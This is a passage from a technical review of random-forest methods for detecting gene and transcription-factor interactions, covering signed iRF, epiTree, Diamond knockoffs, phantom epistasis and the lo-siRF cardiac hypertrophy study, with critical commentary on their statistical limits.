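The recovery is also incomplete. The signed interaction {Giant+, Hunchback+, Krüppel+} correctly includes three proteins that matter at stripe 2, but Giant and Krüppel repress the stripe 2 enhancer. In introducing their method, Kumbier and colleagues describe features enriched at active enhancers as potential activators and depleted ones as potential repressors. Under that reading, the plus signs wrongly mark Giant and Krüppel as potential activators.

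Kumbier and colleagues also used the triple to make new predictions. They took every leaf whose path contained the signed set, kept only the thresholds on the three factors, and combined the leaves into a single predictor. Among enhancers that earlier experiments had shown to be active, 11 had a predicted probability of activity above 0.99. Nine of the 11 have annotations for head-to-tail patterns. Seven of the 11 lie next to known targets of this gene network, such as *knirps*, *hairy* and *giant*, and the other four lie next to genes with unknown function. Several of the enhancers are neighbours, so the 11 represent eight places in the genome.

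The enhancers were already known to be active, so the prediction is about which proteins regulate them. Only binding data support it, because the predictor uses no other data. Kumbier and colleagues do not report how many of the other active enhancers have head-to-tail patterns, so it is unclear whether nine of 11 is more than expected. A direct test would be to remove the binding sites for the three proteins, singly and in combination, from one of the less-studied enhancers.

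### Gap genes in expression images

The last application uses images of where genes are active in the embryo. Giant, Hunchback, Krüppel, Knirps, Tailless and Huckebein are the proteins made by the gap genes, which are active in broad bands along the head-to-tail axis and largely repress one another within their own bands. Researchers have worked out much of this network in the laboratory. Kumbier and colleagues compared their own results with 11 known links, all repressive.

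The images came from the Berkeley Drosophila Genome Project, and earlier work had reduced each one to 405 pixels. Wu and colleagues had then used non-negative matrix factorisation to break the images down into 21 "principal patterns", regions of the embryo that combine to reproduce the expression of individual genes. This method approximates each image as a weighted sum of the patterns, with no negative weights or pattern values.

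Kumbier and colleagues trained a forest for each of five striped patterns along the head-to-tail axis. Each forest used the levels of transcription factor genes at a pixel to predict whether that pixel belonged to the pattern. The team trained the forests on 300 randomly chosen pixels and tested them on the other 105.

The filters left 101 signed interactions across the five patterns, and many of the signs here were negative. For example, Krüppel's band could be predicted from low Giant and high Paired, another patterning factor. Almost all the interactions had a precision above 0.8, which Kumbier and colleagues take as evidence that the embryo encodes position redundantly.

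The precision is high partly because they divided the pixels at random. Neighbouring pixels have similar expression, and most test pixels sit next to training pixels, so the test is easier than predicting a new region or embryo. Some results also suggest that the filters let irrelevant members of an interaction through. Low Hunchback predicts one pattern with a precision of 0.845 when combined with high Runt and 0.846 when combined with low Runt. Both sets passed the filters, although the direction of Runt evidently makes no difference.

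Kumbier and colleagues compared the interactions with the known network. For each pair of linked gap genes, they checked whether an interaction that predicts a pattern where one gene is active contains the other gene. They found such an interaction in at least one direction for all 11 links, with low levels of the other gene, as repression would require. Many of the interactions also included Caudal, which is known to work with the gap genes.

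This result measures only how many known links the method finds. The same procedure pairs genes that the list of 11 does not link, such as Knirps with the front band of Giant, and Krüppel with Tailless. Some of these links may be real, but Kumbier and colleagues do not count them, so the rate of false links is unknown. Two genes with separate bands will also produce a negative sign whether one represses the other or a third gene keeps them apart. The images alone therefore could not have shown the repression, which geneticists established by other means, such as observing how the bands shift in mutant embryos.

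## What can be proved or tested about a recovered interaction

Signed iRF returned 34 pairs and seven triples of fly transcription factors, but neither its stability scores nor its filters estimate how many of them are false. Yu's group has responded with a theorem about which sets of features a forest can reveal and a significance test on held-out data. Other groups have adapted methods that limit the share of false findings among the interactions reported. In studies of DNA variants, an unmeasured variant can produce a false interaction that passes all of these checks.

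### A theorem about threshold rules

Behr and colleagues assume that the expected outcome is a baseline plus a sum of threshold rules, a structure they call the locally spiky sparse model:

E(Y | X) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼRⱼ

Each Rⱼ equals 1 if all the features in rule *j* are on the required side of their thresholds, and 0 otherwise. An AND rule for A and B is one rule with two features. The additive pair from earlier, where A and B each add 30 points to a 10% baseline, is two rules with one feature each. Most earlier theory of random forests assumed that the outcome changes smoothly with the features. Behr and colleagues used thresholds instead because many molecular processes switch on abruptly.

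They then define a measure called depth-weighted prevalence. It uses a random path that starts at the root of a randomly chosen tree and takes either branch with equal probability at each split. Ignoring splits that barely reduce the mixing, they record each feature and its direction the first time it appears on the path. The depth-weighted prevalence of a signed set is the probability that this record contains the whole set. Unlike the prevalence in iRF, it does not depend on how many observations take each branch.

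For a set with *s* members, this probability is at most 2⁻ˢ. The record contains A+ only if the coin toss at the first split on A sends the path to the high side, and each other member likewise requires a particular result from a separate toss. The probability is below 2⁻ˢ if some paths end before they have split on all the members.

The table gives the values for unlimited data in which A and B are each high half the time. The AND values are from Behr and colleagues' worked example with the signs reversed, and the additive values follow from the same reasoning.

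| Signed set | Upper limit | AND rule | Additive pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A+, B+} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {A+, B−} | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| {A+} | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

Under the AND rule, half of the trees split on A first, and A+ appears on half of their paths. The other half split on B first and split on A only if B is high, so A+ appears on a quarter of their paths. A+ therefore appears on 3/8 of paths on average. Under the additive rule, every path splits on both features.

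The pair {A+, B+} reaches its limit in both columns, so its prevalence alone cannot show an interaction. The difference is in the single feature, which reaches its own limit only if A has a separate additive effect. Behr and colleagues prove that this holds in general. As the data grow, the sets that reach the limit are exactly the true rules and unions of true rules, whatever the sizes of the effects. The individual rules are the sets that contain no smaller set on the list. (The preprint prints this condition the wrong way round, which would select the largest sets.)

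When the true rule is an OR, such as "A or B is high", the set that reaches its limit is {A−, B−}, even though high values cause the activity. This happens because the indicator of "A or B is high" equals 1 minus the indicator of "A and B are both low".

The theorem also guarantees a minimum gap between true and false sets, but that minimum is small. With four relevant features in the data, it guarantees at best that a false set stays about 3% below its limit, and with eight, about 0.2%. The gaps in the table are much larger, at 25% and 50%. Still, telling true from false sets in a complicated dataset could require very precise estimates.

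### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires independent features. Behr and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring DNA variants are not independent and suggest keeping only variants that lie far apart. Binding measurements in fly embryos are not independent either, and they cannot be thinned out in the same way.

The rules must also not share features. Suppose that a segment is active if A and B are both high or both low. This is the sum of the rules {A+, B+} and {A−, B−}, but it is also 1 minus the sum of the rules {A+, B−} and {A−, B+}. Both descriptions fit the data perfectly, so no algorithm can determine which sets are the true ones. Shared features are probably common in biology, as Zelda's many partners in the fly data suggest.

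The proof also requires the number of candidate features at each split to be a fixed share of all features. If the forest considers too many candidates, the strongest feature is always at the root and reaches its limit alone, even if it only works as part of a rule. If it considers too few, trees run out of observations before splitting on the relevant features. When few features matter, the best share in theory is about half. With 2,500 features, iRF's default is 50 candidates, or 2%. Reweighting probably compensates for some of this difference, but the proof does not cover reweighting.

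The theorem is about LSSFind, a simpler algorithm than iterative random forests. LSSFind lists every set whose depth-weighted prevalence comes close to the limit. Behr and colleagues left out the weighted rounds, random intersection trees and bootstrap because they make the analysis much harder.

LSSFind was tested on 1,000 simulated observations with 20 features, and only exact matches counted as recovery. It almost always recovered a single rule of two, three or four features. It usually recovered two rules of two features each unless the data were noisy, but it rarely recovered two rules of three or four features each. Correlated features and overlapping rules both made the results worse.

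LSSFind did better than signed iRF when only exact matches counted. On the more complicated rules, signed iRF did better under a lenient score that required only that the right features appear somewhere in the output. This fits how biologists have used iRF, to shorten the list of candidates. The theorem supports the idea that features in a rule share decision paths, but it does not give an error rate for any particular dataset.

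### Testing candidates on people the search never used

Behr, Kumbier and colleagues (2024), in *Learning epistatic polygenic phenotypes with Boolean interactions*, built a pipeline called epiTree that uses iRF to find candidate interactions in a training set, then tests their significance on data from people outside that set.

Behr and colleagues chose red hair as their main trait because geneticists already knew of interactions that affect it. Of 337,535 unrelated white British volunteers in the UK Biobank, 15,326 reported red hair. The researchers drew 15,000 of them and 15,000 people with other hair colours, and used 26,000 people for training and 4,000 for testing.

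The data contained about 15 million variants, too many to search directly. The program PrediXcan therefore estimated from each person's variants how active about 10,000 genes would be in skin. iRF searched these estimates for interacting genes, then searched the variants within a million letters of the genes it found.

For a pair of genes A and B, the test works as follows:

1. On the training data, fit the null model, which adds the predictions of one small tree for A and one small tree for B.
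2. On the same data, fit the interaction model, a single small tree that can split on both genes.
3. Compare the two models' predictions on the test data. If the interaction model is no better, set the p-value to 1.
4. Otherwise, draw many bootstrap samples from the test data. In each, simulate hair colours from the null model, and calculate how strongly the real and the simulated colours favour the interaction model.
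5. The p-value is the share of samples in which the real colours favour it less than the simulated ones do.

For a candidate interaction among three or more genes, the null model divides the genes into two groups. Genes may interact within a group but not between groups, and the test uses the division that predicts best. The null model can therefore represent an interacting pair plus an unrelated third gene, a false triple that siRF's filters can let through.

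### The scale of the test

The null model adds probabilities, whereas logistic regression, the usual method, adds the logarithms of the odds. Behr and colleagues consider it an advantage to work directly with the probability of having the trait. However, half the people in their sample have red hair, compared with 4.5% of the volunteers. Red-haired people were about 21 times as likely to be sampled as others, and this changes which pairs look additive. The table shows an invented pair that is perfectly additive in the population.

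| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Additive expectation for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1% | 5% | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Balanced sample | 18% | 53% | 53% | 68% | 88% |

In the balanced sample, the joint effect is 20 points below the additive expectation, so epiTree could report an interaction that is absent on the probability scale in the population. Logistic regression avoids this problem because the sampling multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, which leaves the interaction term unchanged.

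### Red hair and multiple sclerosis

iRF predicted red hair well in the test set. If one picks a red-haired person and another person at random, it gives the red-haired one the higher score 93% of the time, compared with 90% for a penalised logistic regression and 88% for an ordinary random forest.

Behr and colleagues kept the sets with a stability score above 0.5 and removed those whose genes were strongly correlated because they lie close together. This left ten pairs, six triples and two sets of four at the gene level. Most combine the region around *MC1R*, a pigmentation gene on chromosome 16, with *ASIP* on another chromosome. *Genome-wide study of hair colour in UK Biobank* had already reported this interaction, using logistic regression to test for interactions between variants in *MC1R* and other variants associated with red hair. epiTree found it without *MC1R* being specified in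 advance, which shows that the search can detect a strong signal. Both studies used the UK Biobank, so this is not an independent replication.

The gene names in the results are less reliable than the regions. The pair *ASIP*–*TUBB3* had a significant p-value in epiTree but not in logistic regression, because the chance of red hair does not rise or fall steadily with the estimated activity of *TUBB3*. A quarter of the weight in that estimate comes from one variant that is strongly associated with red hair. *TUBB3* is close to *MC1R*, so its estimated activity may only reflect variation in *MC1R*.

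For *ASIP*–*DEF8*, only logistic regression found a significant interaction. On the test data, the four models, with and without an interaction, had prediction errors between 0.620 and 0.630, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Adding the interaction therefore barely improved prediction, despite the significant p-value.

The best triple, *ASIP* with *DBNDD1* and *SPIRE2*, remained significant after correction for the number of tests. However, *DBNDD1* and *SPIRE2* are only 200,000 base pairs apart, and Behr and colleagues say they cannot rule out an effect of linkage. They also describe the interaction between *CDK10* and *SIAH2* as novel in their discussion, although they report in their results section that neither epiTree nor logistic regression found it significant.

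The second trait, multiple sclerosis, is a more realistic test because its genetics are more complicated. The forests predicted it poorly, with areas under the curve of 0.58 for men and 0.63 for women, where 0.5 is chance. Still, 209 interactions between genes on different chromosomes in men, and 60 in women, had stability scores above 0.5. None was significant after correction, and most had a p-value of 1, meaning that a tree with the interaction predicted no better than two separate trees. The test may have missed some real interactions, but the result shows that a stability score is weak evidence for an interaction when the forest predicts poorly.

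Seven of the 269 had uncorrected p-values below 0.1, fewer than the 27 expected by chance if the p-values were evenly spread. All seven include *HLA-DRB1* or its neighbour *HLA-DRB5*, in the region most strongly associated with multiple sclerosis. Behr and colleagues note that five involve genes linked to the disease or related processes. Their standard for a link is loose, as they count *POC5* because mutations in it are associated with body mass index, a risk factor for the disease.

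### Estimating the share of false pairs

Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all those reported. At a rate of 20%, a list of 34 pairs would contain about seven false ones. *DeepROCK* was designed to control this rate for neural networks, and its successor Diamond, described in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, works with several kinds of model, including tree ensembles.

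Diamond uses "knockoffs", artificial copies of the features that serve as a control group. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as its original, but it carries no extra information about the outcome. The procedure has five steps:

1. Generate a knockoff for every feature.
2. Train the model on the originals and knockoffs together.
3. Score every pair of features, including pairs that contain knockoffs, by how strongly the model appears to use them jointly.
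4. Fit a regression that predicts each pair's score from the separate importance of its members, and keep only the part of the score that the regression does not explain.
5. Rank the pairs by this remainder, and choose the lowest cut-off at which the estimated false discovery rate is still within the target.

The estimate in step 5 comes from counting pairs. With 30 features there are 435 pairs of originals, 870 pairs that mix an original with another feature's knockoff, and 435 pairs of two knockoffs. If all the pairs were noise, subtracting the number of double-knockoff pairs above any cut-off from the number of mixed pairs above it would give, on average, the number of original pairs above it. This difference therefore estimates how many of the reported pairs are false. If 40 original pairs, nine mixed pairs and one double-knockoff pair pass the cut-off, the estimated share of false pairs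 is (9 − 1)/40 = 20%.

Step 4 addresses a weakness also found in iRF, where two features with strong separate effects look like an interacting pair. In simulations with ten different rules and 20,000 observations, the false discovery rate stayed within the target only with this step. Diamond tends to overestimate the error and so misses some real interactions. It handles only pairs, and its error estimate is valid only if false pairs and knockoff pairs have similar scores.

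Diamond's developers also analysed the 7,809 fly DNA segments and compared the method's five highest-ranked pairs with the list of known interactions that Basu and colleagues had compiled. Three of the five were on the list when Diamond used a simple neural network or boosted trees, four with a factorisation machine, and all five with a transformer. The comparison measures agreement with iRF more than accuracy, since the list came from iRF.

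The top five pairs from the simple neural network are Twist with each of Zelda, Bicoid, Krüppel, Snail and Zeste. Twist's presence in every pair suggests that some of its separate effect may have remained after step 4. siRF's filters removed one of these pairs, Krüppel–Twist.

Snail–Twist is not on the list, but the developers cite research showing that Snail represses Twist's targets. They explain Twist–Zeste by a chain of known interactions from Twist through other proteins to Zeste. This is weak support, because a densely connected network contains such a chain for almost any pair. The developers acknowledge that Diamond cannot separate direct interactions from those that arise through a third feature.

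Knockoffs are generated at random, and *Distilling direct effects via conditional differential gene expression analysis* reports that running a knockoff analysis twice on the same data usually selects different features. It also reports that, at a target false discovery rate of 20%, the standard filter must select at least five features or none. Diamond's formula for pairs drops the term that causes this minimum, so the top pair has an estimated error of zero whenever no knockoff pair ranks above it, which makes the guarantee weak for a short list.

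*Nonparametric IPSS* controls false discoveries for random forests, but only for single features. None of these methods gives an error rate for the larger combinations that iRF was designed to find.

### Interactions created by an unmeasured variant

A genetic study can pass every check described so far and still report an interaction that does not exist. Suppose variants 1 and 2 are neighbours on a chromosome, and an unmeasured variant nearby adds 10 units to a trait. The unmeasured variant occurs on half of the chromosomes that carry both measured variants and on no others.

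| Measured variants | Share of chromosomes | Share of these with the unmeasured variant | Average effect on the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 only | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| 2 only | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Both | 40% | 50% | 5 |

Variants 1 and 2 seem to follow an AND rule with an effect of 5 units, but neither affects the trait. The effect comes from an unmeasured variant acting alone, whose r squared with each of them is only 0.25. If variant 1 were perfectly correlated with the unmeasured variant, variant 1 would explain the whole effect and the interaction would disappear. *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)* shows that the false interaction also disappears if one of the measured variants is independent of the other and of all the variants that affect the trait.

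More data do not help, because the estimated interaction only gets closer to 5 units. The interaction would be stable across bootstrap samples and would pass a held-out test like epiTree's, because the pair does predict the trait better than the two variants do separately. This is why Behr and colleagues discarded interactions between neighbouring genes, and why the neighbouring loci *TTN* and *CCDC141* need special care in the heart muscle study.

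The effect of a single unmeasured variant can be hard to distinguish from an interaction, even one that replicates. In a 2014 report, since retracted, Hemani and colleagues measured the activity of 7,339 genes in the blood of 846 people and found 501 interactions, 30 of which replicated. Wood and colleagues replied with *Another explanation for apparent epistasis*, which used sequences from 450 people to show that single unmeasured variants could explain those 30.

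Hemani and colleagues objected that this mechanism could not account for pairs in which one variant is near the gene and the other is far away, often on another chromosome. Their later work undermined this objection. In *Retraction Note*, Hemani, Shakhbazov and colleagues (2021) explain that their statistical test produces too many false positives when a variant near the gene has a large additive effect and the measured variants track it imperfectly.

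Uneven noise is one way this can happen. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people carry variant 1, and half of those 100 also carry an unmeasured variant that raises the trait by two standard deviations. The trait's variance is then twice as high among carriers of variant 1 as among everyone else. We then test whether variant 1 interacts with variant 2, an unrelated variant on another chromosome that half of the people carry. By chance, the unmeasured variant will differ somewhat in frequency between carriers of variant 1 who have variant 2 and those who don't. A standard test assumes equal noise in all groups, so it estimates the interaction's standard error as 0.22 instead of the true 0.29. At a 5% threshold, it would find a false interaction about 14% of the time.

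This may explain why, in the 2014 report, a variant near the gene *MBNL1* seemed to interact with variants on 14 chromosomes in nearly the same pattern each time. A single poorly tracked variant near *MBNL1* could produce all of these apparent interactions.

The correction took almost six years. Joseph Powell, the study's senior researcher, told Retraction Watch (*Authors — except one — retract 2014 Nature paper on genetics*, 2021) that the team first submitted a short addendum in October 2015. Reviewers' questions led to further research, and the simulations required hundreds of billions of tests. All 14 researchers accepted the new interpretation, but one of them, Greg Gibson, opposed the retraction, arguing that it unfairly stigmatized the work and would discourage scientists from correcting themselves.

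The uneven noise in this example should not affect epiTree's analysis of red hair. Red hair is a yes-or-no trait, so the mix of people with and without the unmeasured variant changes the probability of the trait in a group but adds no further scatter, and epiTree simulates its comparison data from such probabilities. epiTree's estimates of gene activity could also cause errors. *Transcriptome-wide gene-gene interaction associations elucidate pathways and functional enrichment of complex traits* used similar estimates to test all pairs of genes and confirmed that both LD and imperfect estimates can produce false interactions.

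Ignatieva and Ferreira conclude that the problem remains unsolved. The best available remedy is to adjust for all known additive effects in the region, but nobody can check whether that is enough, because the responsible variant may be missing from the data.

### How much interactions contribute to human traits

Geneticists disagree about how much gene interaction there is to find. *Beneath the surface of the sum* points out that genes constantly work together in cells, yet scans for interactions in human populations find almost nothing. The essay argues that this is because biological epistasis mostly appears as additive variation in a population.

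Suppose that two independent variants each occur in half of the population and each double a trait, so that its value is 1 in people with neither variant, 2 in people with one, and 4 in people with both. If the effects added, people with both would have a value of 3, so there is a clear interaction on this scale. Yet the interaction accounts for only 5% of the variation between people, and the variants' separate effects account for the other 95%. Even under a strict AND rule, where only people with both variants have the trait, the separate effects account for two thirds of the variation.

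Hemani, Knott and Haley (2013), by contrast, argued from evolutionary theory that most of the genetic variation that persists under natural selection is non-additive, and that studies miss it because they measure variants near the responsible ones. If each measured variant has an r squared of 0.8 with a responsible variant, and the responsible variants are independent, a study captures 80% of the additive variation but only 64% of the variation from a two-way interaction and 51% from a three-way one. Imperfect linkage disequilibrium can therefore hide real interactions as well as create false ones.

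Chatelain, Lessard and colleagues report the largest counts in *Atlas of epistasis*. They searched 502 traits in the UK Biobank and found 152,519 significant interactions in 68 of them. Of these interactions, 3,398, in 19 traits, replicated in the Finnish FinnGen data, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Replication is weaker evidence that they aren't due to unmeasured variants, because British and Finnish people share much of their LD, and the retracted interactions had also replicated.

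## From single variants to gene loci: the heart muscle study

Red hair gave epiTree a strong signal, but most human traits depend on many variants with small effects. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*, adapted signed iRF to such traits as low-signal signed iterative random forests (lo-siRF). They applied it to the left ventricle, the chamber of the heart that pumps blood around the body. Thickening of its muscle (left ventricular hypertrophy) raises the risk of heart failure, irregular heart rhythms and sudden death. It can come from a single mutation, as in inherited hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, or from many genetic and environmental influences together.

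The study was a collaboration between Yu's group and the laboratory of Euan Ashley, a cardiologist and geneticist at Stanford. *Nature Cardiovascular Research* published the final version in June 2025. The figures below come from the preprint and its revision.

### Measuring the hearts

The UK Biobank had heart MRI scans of 44,503 participants at the time. Outlining the muscle by hand on each scan would have taken too long, so the team used a neural network that other researchers had trained on 93,500 hand-outlined images from 4,875 participants. The network marks the muscle on each slice of a scan, usually about ten slices per heart. Adding up the marked areas gives the volume of the muscle, and multiplying by a density of 1.05 grams per millilitre gives its mass. Large people have large hearts, so Wang and colleagues divided the mass by body surface area to get the left ventricular mass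 index.

They kept 29,661 unrelated White British participants and divided them at random into three groups:

| Group | People | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 15,000 | GWAS screen on all 15,000, then 10,000 to grow the forests and 5,000 to choose which loci to test |
| Validation | 5,000 | Size of the screen, prediction check, permutation test |
| Test | 9,661 | None described in the preprint's methods |

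### Cutting 15 million variants to 1,405

The genetic data contained about 15 million variants. The Biobank had measured 805,426 of them directly and inferred the rest from the way people inherit neighbouring variants together. A forest cannot search so many features, so Wang and colleagues first ran a GWAS on the training group with two programs. PLINK fits a separate regression for each variant, and BOLT-LMM uses a model that also accounts for the combined small effects of other variants. Both analyses adjusted for sex, age, height, weight and ancestry. The researchers took the 1,000 variants with the lowest p-values from each program. The two lists shared 595 variants, leaving 1,405.

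These are the variants with the strongest separate associations, although *Behind the Science* (Kay, 2026), a Stanford Medicine article about the study, describes them as the variants most likely to form partnerships. The screen would therefore miss an interaction whose members have no separate effects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the screen could be better and suggest MAPIT, a method for finding variants involved in interactions without having to identify their partners.

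Chance also affects which variants pass the screen. Even if no variant had any effect, about 1,000 of 15 million would have p-values below 0.00007, so a variant needs a p-value of roughly that size or smaller to make the list. In a sample of 15,000 people, a variant at this threshold explains about 0.1% of the variation in heart mass.

*IGF1R*, a gene that became central to the study, probably falls below that level. Khurshid, Lazarte and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical and genetic associations of deep learning-derived cardiac magnetic resonance-based left ventricular*, ran a GWAS of the same trait on 43,230 UK Biobank participants. Their reported p-value implies that their best variant at *IGF1R* explains about 0.07% of the variation. In a random sample of 15,000 people, such a variant would pass the screen about one time in five. *IGF1R* did pass, but other loci with effects of the same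 size probably did not, and a different 15,000 people would have produced a different list. lo-siRF draws its bootstrap samples after the screen, so its stability scores do not reflect this instability.

The GWAS screen selected variants partly for their association with heart mass in the same people later used to train the forest. An association that arose by chance in those people therefore reappears in most of the bootstrap samples, but it should disappear in the validation group.

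### Comparing the heaviest and lightest hearts

Wang and colleagues first tried to predict the mass index itself, but all their models did slightly worse on new people than always guessing the average. They therefore switched to classification, labelling people with the highest values as high and people with the lowest values as low, and leaving out everyone in between.

Because any cut-off would be arbitrary, they used three, taking the top and bottom 15%, 20% and 25%. Men have heavier hearts than women even after adjusting for body size, so they set the limits separately for each sex. Depending on the cut-off, the lower limit for the high group was 55.4 to 58.5 grams per square metre in men and 43.8 to 46.1 in women. The upper limit for the low group was 43.8 to 46.0 in men and 35.1 to 36.8 in women.

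People with very heavy or very light hearts are easier to tell apart than people with similar heart weights, and the researchers argue that those with unusually heavy hearts are the ones who matter for hypertrophy. Using only the extremes reduces the sample from the 10,000 people available to grow the forest to about 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000, depending on the cut-off.

They then trained a signed iRF at each cut-off, with three rounds of weighting, 500 trees per forest and 50 bootstrap samples. Variants have signs in this model, as transcription factors did in the fly data. A plus typically means that a person carries one or two copies of the less common letter, and a minus means that the person carries none.

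### Whether so weak a model is worth interpreting

In the validation group, the forests had an average balanced accuracy of about 55%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentages of the high and low groups that the model classifies correctly, so guessing would give 50%. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the measure that epiTree used for red hair, was 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

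Wang and colleagues give several reasons for interpreting this model. It predicted better than chance, which they note is not guaranteed for so variable a trait. It also did slightly better than the alternatives, which included two kinds of penalised logistic regression, an ordinary random forest, a support vector machine, a small neural network, an automated program that combines many models, and a polygenic score. The one exception was at the 15% cut-off, where it came second on classification accuracy. Finally, the purpose was to choose candidates for laboratory experiments, so a false candidate would waste some laboratory work but would not be accepted as a finding.

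The AUROC of 0.58 is also too high to be luck. With about 2,000 people in the validation set at the 20% cut-off, its standard error is about 0.013, so it is six standard errors above the 0.5 expected by chance. The lead over the other models is less certain, because a difference of one point (0.01) is smaller than one standard error.

The team first tried to predict which participants had a diagnosis of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. No method passed the prediction check, as none reached a balanced accuracy above 50%, so the team dropped the diagnosis and turned to heart mass measured from MRI.

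The first argument against interpreting the forest is that it explains little of the variation in heart mass. If heart mass follows a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.58 between the top and bottom fifths means the model's score accounts for about 1% of the variation in the whole population. Khurshid and colleagues estimate that common variants account for about 26%. A perfect additive score built from those variants would reach an AUROC of about 0.87 on the same task. A model that explains about 1% of the variation, including the variants' separate effects, cannot establish epistasis as a key driver of cardiac hypertrophy, though Kay writes that the study did so.

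The check was also easy to pass. Yu and Kumbier leave the threshold to the analyst, and here the model only had to do better than random guessing. It passed on the third version of the problem, after attempts to predict the diagnosis and the continuous index had both failed. Each change had a sensible reason, but with a low threshold, a model is more likely to pass in one of several attempts than in a single attempt.

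The epiTree forest for multiple sclerosis in men, also from Yu's group, had the same AUROC, but none of its 209 stable interactions was significant on held-out people after correction. The heart study applied more filters, so its list is much shorter.

The forests predicted only slightly better than the rival methods. One of these, penalised logistic regression, has no interaction terms, so the forests should have beaten it clearly if interactions contributed much to the signal. The prediction check therefore supports the claim that the forests contain some genetic signal, but most of that signal could come from the separate effects of individual variants.

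### Why single variants gave unstable scores

Signed iRF normally scores sets of individual features. Wang and colleagues found that scores for individual variants varied greatly between runs, because the signal was weak and neighbouring variants were highly correlated.

Suppose two loci each contain 20 variants that are near copies of one another, and each locus has a variant on 40% of a tree's decision paths, independently of the other locus. Both loci then appear together on 16% of paths. But the variants can form 400 pairs across the two loci, so each pair appears on only about 0.04% of paths. The two loci often appear together, but it is close to random which of the 400 pairs appears most often.

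lo-siRF therefore assigns each variant to one locus, using a program called ANNOVAR. A variant inside a gene, or within 1,000 letters of its ends, belongs to that gene's locus. A variant further away belongs to the gap between two genes, and the locus takes both names, as in *LOC157273;TNKS*. The search with random intersection trees then looks for sets of loci. With the study's settings (500 intersection trees, five children per node and a depth of three), the earlier calculation puts the prevalence needed for an even chance of recovery at about 6%. The pair of loci in the example would pass easily, and no single pair of variants would come close.

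As with the grouped features that Basu and colleagues proposed, the result does not show which member of a locus is responsible.

### The local stability score

Large loci have an advantage under this grouping, since a locus with 100 variants has more chances to appear on a path than a locus with five. Wang and colleagues address this by scoring each person separately and comparing people. For a forest *T*, a set of signed loci *G* and a person *i*, the local stability importance score is

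LSI_T(*G*, *i*) = D_T(*G*, *i*) / |*T*|

Here |*T*| is the number of trees, and D_T(*G*, *i*) is the number of trees in which the person's path uses at least one signed variant from every locus in *G*. If a person's path includes a *CCDC141* variant and an *IGF1R* variant, each with the required sign, in 60 of 500 trees, their score for that pair is 0.12. *G* can also be a single locus, so each locus has its own score.

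A large locus raises scores in both the high and low groups, so its size has less effect on the difference between them. However, loci with many variants still have an advantage in an earlier step, when lo-siRF keeps only the 25 loci with the highest average scores for individual testing. The screen increased this advantage by keeping groups of correlated variants whole.

*Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (Vuk, Ihlo and Behr, 2025) gives a mathematical guarantee for a similar score. The score measures how often a signed set of features appears on one person's paths, ignoring splits that barely reduce the mixing. The method keeps a set only if it appears on nearly all of these paths and its depth-weighted prevalence in the whole forest is close to the maximum. If the outcome is a sum of threshold rules and some further conditions hold,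 the method recovers the rules that apply to that person as the data grow. The guarantee is unlikely to help lo-siRF, because hardly any pair of loci will appear on nearly all of a person's paths in a forest that draws from 1,405 weak and correlated variants.

Vuk and colleagues also point out that "interaction" has no fixed meaning without a model of how the data arise. lo-siRF specifies no such model, so it does not establish on what scale, if any, the effects of its loci depart from additivity.

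### From scores to a ranking

For each candidate, lo-siRF runs a permutation test on the validation group:

1. Calculate every person's local stability score for the candidate.
2. Take the difference between the average scores of high and low people.
3. Shuffle the labels "high" and "low" 10,000 times and recalculate the difference each time.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

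Before this test, interactions had to pass siRF's filters, which included a stability score above 0.5. The precision gain and the dependence score each had to be positive in at least one bootstrap sample, whereas Kumbier and colleagues had required half of the samples. The looser rule didn't change the final list, because the interactions on it had positive values in all or nearly all samples. Their precision was close to 0.5, however, so people to whom the forest applied an interaction were hardly more likely than others to have a heavy heart.

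The candidate then needed a p-value below 0.1 at all three cut-offs. This is a weaker requirement than passing three independent tests, because the people at the 15% cut-off are also among those at 20% and 25%. If the three forests scored people identically, a locus with no effect would pass about 4% of the time, compared with 0.1% for independent tests. Wang and colleagues use the p-values to rank the candidates, not as evidence of significance.

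The test asks whether the forest uses a pair of loci more often for people with heavy hearts (the high group) than for people with light hearts (the low group). Two loci with separate effects can produce this difference without interacting. Suppose that 55% of the high group and 50% of the low group carry the relevant variant at locus A, that the same percentages apply at locus B, and that carrying one variant is unrelated to carrying the other within each group. If a fifth of the trees use both loci for everyone who carries both variants, the average score is 0.0605 in the high group and 0.05 in the low group. With 1,000 people in each group, the p-value would be about 0.01, and the pair would pass.

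siRF's dependence score does not reliably remove such pairs, and none of lo-siRF's steps compares an additive model with an interaction model on held-out people, as epiTree does.

### Six loci and three interactions

Six loci passed. Three interactions also did, and all of them include *CCDC141*.

| Locus | Passed on its own | Interaction with *CCDC141* | Result without hypertensive people |
|---|---|---|---|
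| *CCDC141* | Yes | – | Kept |
| *IGF1R* | Yes | Yes, ranked first | Kept |
| *TTN* | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| *LOC157273;TNKS* | No | Yes | Kept |
| *MIR588;RSPO3* | Yes | No | Not stable at all three cut-offs |
| *LSP1* | Yes | No | Kept |

*TTN* codes for titin, a giant protein that gives muscle its elasticity. *IGF1R* codes for a receptor for a growth hormone and helps regulate the heart's development and metabolism. Much less is known about *CCDC141*. The six loci contain 283 variants that appeared in the forests at all three cut-offs. lo-siRF found no stable interaction of three or more loci, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the weak signal.

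High blood pressure also thickens the heart, so a variant that raises blood pressure could appear to act on heart mass directly. The team repeated the analysis without the 7,371 participants who had hypertension, and all three interactions remained (last column of the table). The repeat used the same 1,405 variants and three quarters of the same people, so it tests the blood pressure explanation but is not a replication.

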